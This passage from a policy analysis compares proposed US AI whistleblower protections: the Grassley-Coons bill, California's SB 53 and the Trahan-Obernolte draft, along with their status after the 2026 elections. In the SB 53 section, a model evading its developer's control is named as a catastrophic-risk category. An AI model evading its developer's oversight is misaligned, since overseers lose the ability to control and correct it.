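Supporters mainly argue that the government needs information only insiders have. Coons, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, said in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that he had long worried that technology companies know much more than regulators about their products' risks. Obernolte, who introduced the House version with the Democrat Ted Lieu, called protecting people who report security flaws "a matter of national security". The 22 groups wrote that earlier technology whistleblowers had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

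The bill would also place little burden on companies. As Bullock and Arnold note, it does not require them to run tests, file reports or delay a product, and they can comply by not retaliating. This may explain the support from people who usually oppose AI regulation, such as Obernolte, who had led an effort to stop states from regulating AI.

The statistics supporters cite are less convincing. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Luskin writes that whistleblowers' tips helped the Justice Department recover nearly $53 billion in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, about 70 percent of the total. Both programmes offer rewards, but Grassley's bill does not. The figures show that insiders know about a lot of wrongdoing, but they don't show that a ban on retaliation alone would expose as much of it.

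Luskin explains that Congress usually offers rewards only after it has set standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. This is partly practical, because rewards are paid from penalties, and a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty.

### Is the bill too narrow?

Luskin wants the bill to cover any failure by a company to follow its own safety and security rules. She gives the rushed tests of GPT-4o as an example. An employee who reported them might have struggled to show a substantial and specific danger, especially since the model passed. Her change would spare employees that difficulty, because it is easier to show that a company broke a written rule than to show a danger. It could also lead companies to write vaguer rules, since staff could report any firm commitment the company broke. That risk seems smaller if the law also requires companies to publish their rules.

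The bill also does not protect people who go to journalists or watchdog groups. It might not have helped the three safety researchers whose dismissal OpenAI defended to CBS News in October 2026, because two of them say they were dismissed over their contacts with outside research groups. The "right to warn" signers wanted protection for warnings to the public, at least where internal processes had failed. Bullock and Arnold defend the limit, arguing that a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Their argument is strong for model designs and methods, but weaker for an opinion or a fact that is already public.

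Sayidali and colleagues, who call the bill the strongest proposal so far, identify three more gaps:

- It helps only people who have already spoken. They cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, finding that broad nondisclosure agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know that. They want an equivalent of Rule 21F-17 for AI.
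- It leaves out unpaid outside testers. A company can cut off a researcher's access after an inconvenient discovery, and the researcher would have no claim.
- It does not mention equity. A court might treat the value of shares in a private company as too speculative to count as lost pay.

Bullock and Arnold would partly answer the first point by saying that a clear federal statute would itself reassure employees. It probably would reassure those who had heard of it, but when signing, employees have only the frightening contract in front of them.

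The text protects equity a little better than the critics suggest. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which could well cover barring a former employee from a tender offer. Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence that would list canceling equity as a form of retaliation. That would remove the doubt, but it would not have helped Kokotajlo. OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign a contract, not because he had reported anything. To stop that practice, Congress would have to regulate the contracts.

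### What California already protects

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars developers of the most advanced models from making or enforcing contracts or policies that prevent certain employees from reporting serious risks. It goes further than Grassley's bill in this respect but is narrower in most others.

| | Grassley's bill | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
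| Dangers that break no law | "Substantial and specific" dangers to safety, health or national security | Specific and substantial dangers that result from a "catastrophic risk" |
| Who can receive a report | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members of Congress, people with authority in the company | The state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority in the company |
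| Contracts | Cannot waive the bill's rights | The company may not make or enforce one that prevents a report |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Court orders and legal fees |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, or if the incident also falls into another category, such as a model evading its developer's control. The engineer who worried about the water supply might therefore have no protection if her tests showed that the model could help a human attacker. This part of the law also covers only employees responsible for such risks, so it would not cover her if she worked on the product and came across the results by chance.

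Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law covers many of the people most likely to discover a catastrophic risk. But employees in other roles could easily overestimate their protection.

SB 53 also helps those employees indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that broke its own framework would therefore break state law, and any employee who reported it could probably rely on California's older whistleblower statute. For the largest companies, this achieves part of what Luskin wanted from Congress.

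### Trahan and Obernolte's draft

On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte, with four other House members, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page bill on AI safety, jobs and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft contains parts of several earlier bipartisan bills, including provisions on whistleblowers.

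The link to the 2024 letters is weaker here than in Grassley's case. LawAI, a legal research group, reports in a commentary that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would protect employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law". The remedies, which include reinstatement and double back pay, are much the same as in Grassley's bill. The summary does not mention dangers that break no law, so the engineer in the example would appear to be protected only when reporting a violation.

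Under the draft, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so skipping a promised test could become a violation of federal law. The engineer would have a case if her company's framework required stronger safeguards than the filter, but probably not if the framework allowed the filter.

It is doubtful that California employees would gain overall. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state whistleblower rules into national standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that her office describes the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but that the text does not distinguish between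 federalizing these laws and overriding them. Staff in California could gain better remedies and coverage for contractors, but lose SB 53's rule against contracts that prevent reports. General whistleblower statutes would still apply, because the draft exempts laws that cover every industry.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman whose group supports Grassley's bill, called overriding the state laws a "generational mistake". The House Democrats' commission on AI also criticised the draft, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get through committee or the House.

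In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It is unclear whether the bill kept the draft's whistleblower clause. Law360 reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee presented a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks.

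### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Grassley's bill has stalled. The Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day he introduced it, and the bill-tracking service LegisLetter recorded no further action by June 2026. PolicySoup, another tracker, still lists it in committee. Only one of the bill's six cosponsors sat on that committee.

The bill was before the labour committee, so Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, could not schedule a vote on it himself. The 22 groups therefore addressed their letter to Bill Cassidy, the labour committee's Republican chairman. Open opposition does not seem to have held up the bill. LegisLetter lists only one organisation that lobbied on it, the software industry group BSA, and lobbying filings do not show which side a group took.

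In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, though the 2025 bill already covered them. The Congressional Record (2026) lists a Grassley-Coons amendment, number 6115, among more than 200 that senators submitted on 24 June. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote.

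By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) describe in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Neither chamber seems to have adopted the whistleblower amendment. If S. 1792 does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Grassley or another sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

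### What Democratic control changes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Of the eight lawmakers who signed the 2024 letters, only Grassley is a Republican. King, an independent, caucuses with the Democrats.

Grassley will lose his chairmanship, but this may not hurt his bill much, since his committee never controlled it. A member of the new majority will chair the labour committee. Coons could introduce the bill as lead sponsor, with Grassley bringing Republican votes. They would need some of those votes because most bills need 60 to get past a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill.

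The other signatories will find it easier to demand answers. Warren is the senior Democrat on the banking committee and in line to chair it. As chair, she could issue a subpoena with Democratic votes alone if the committee's rules on subpoenas stay the same. She could also ask the SEC what it did about the complaint over OpenAI's contracts, although the agency might decline to answer.

Schatz and Luján sit on the commerce committee, which could take up the questions about compute and testing that Kwon left open. Trahan will be in the House majority. So will the 20 Democrats who, Constantin reports, also asked Altman in their October letter to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists. All of them will still need a committee's support for a subpoena, but the committee's chair will now usually be from their own party.
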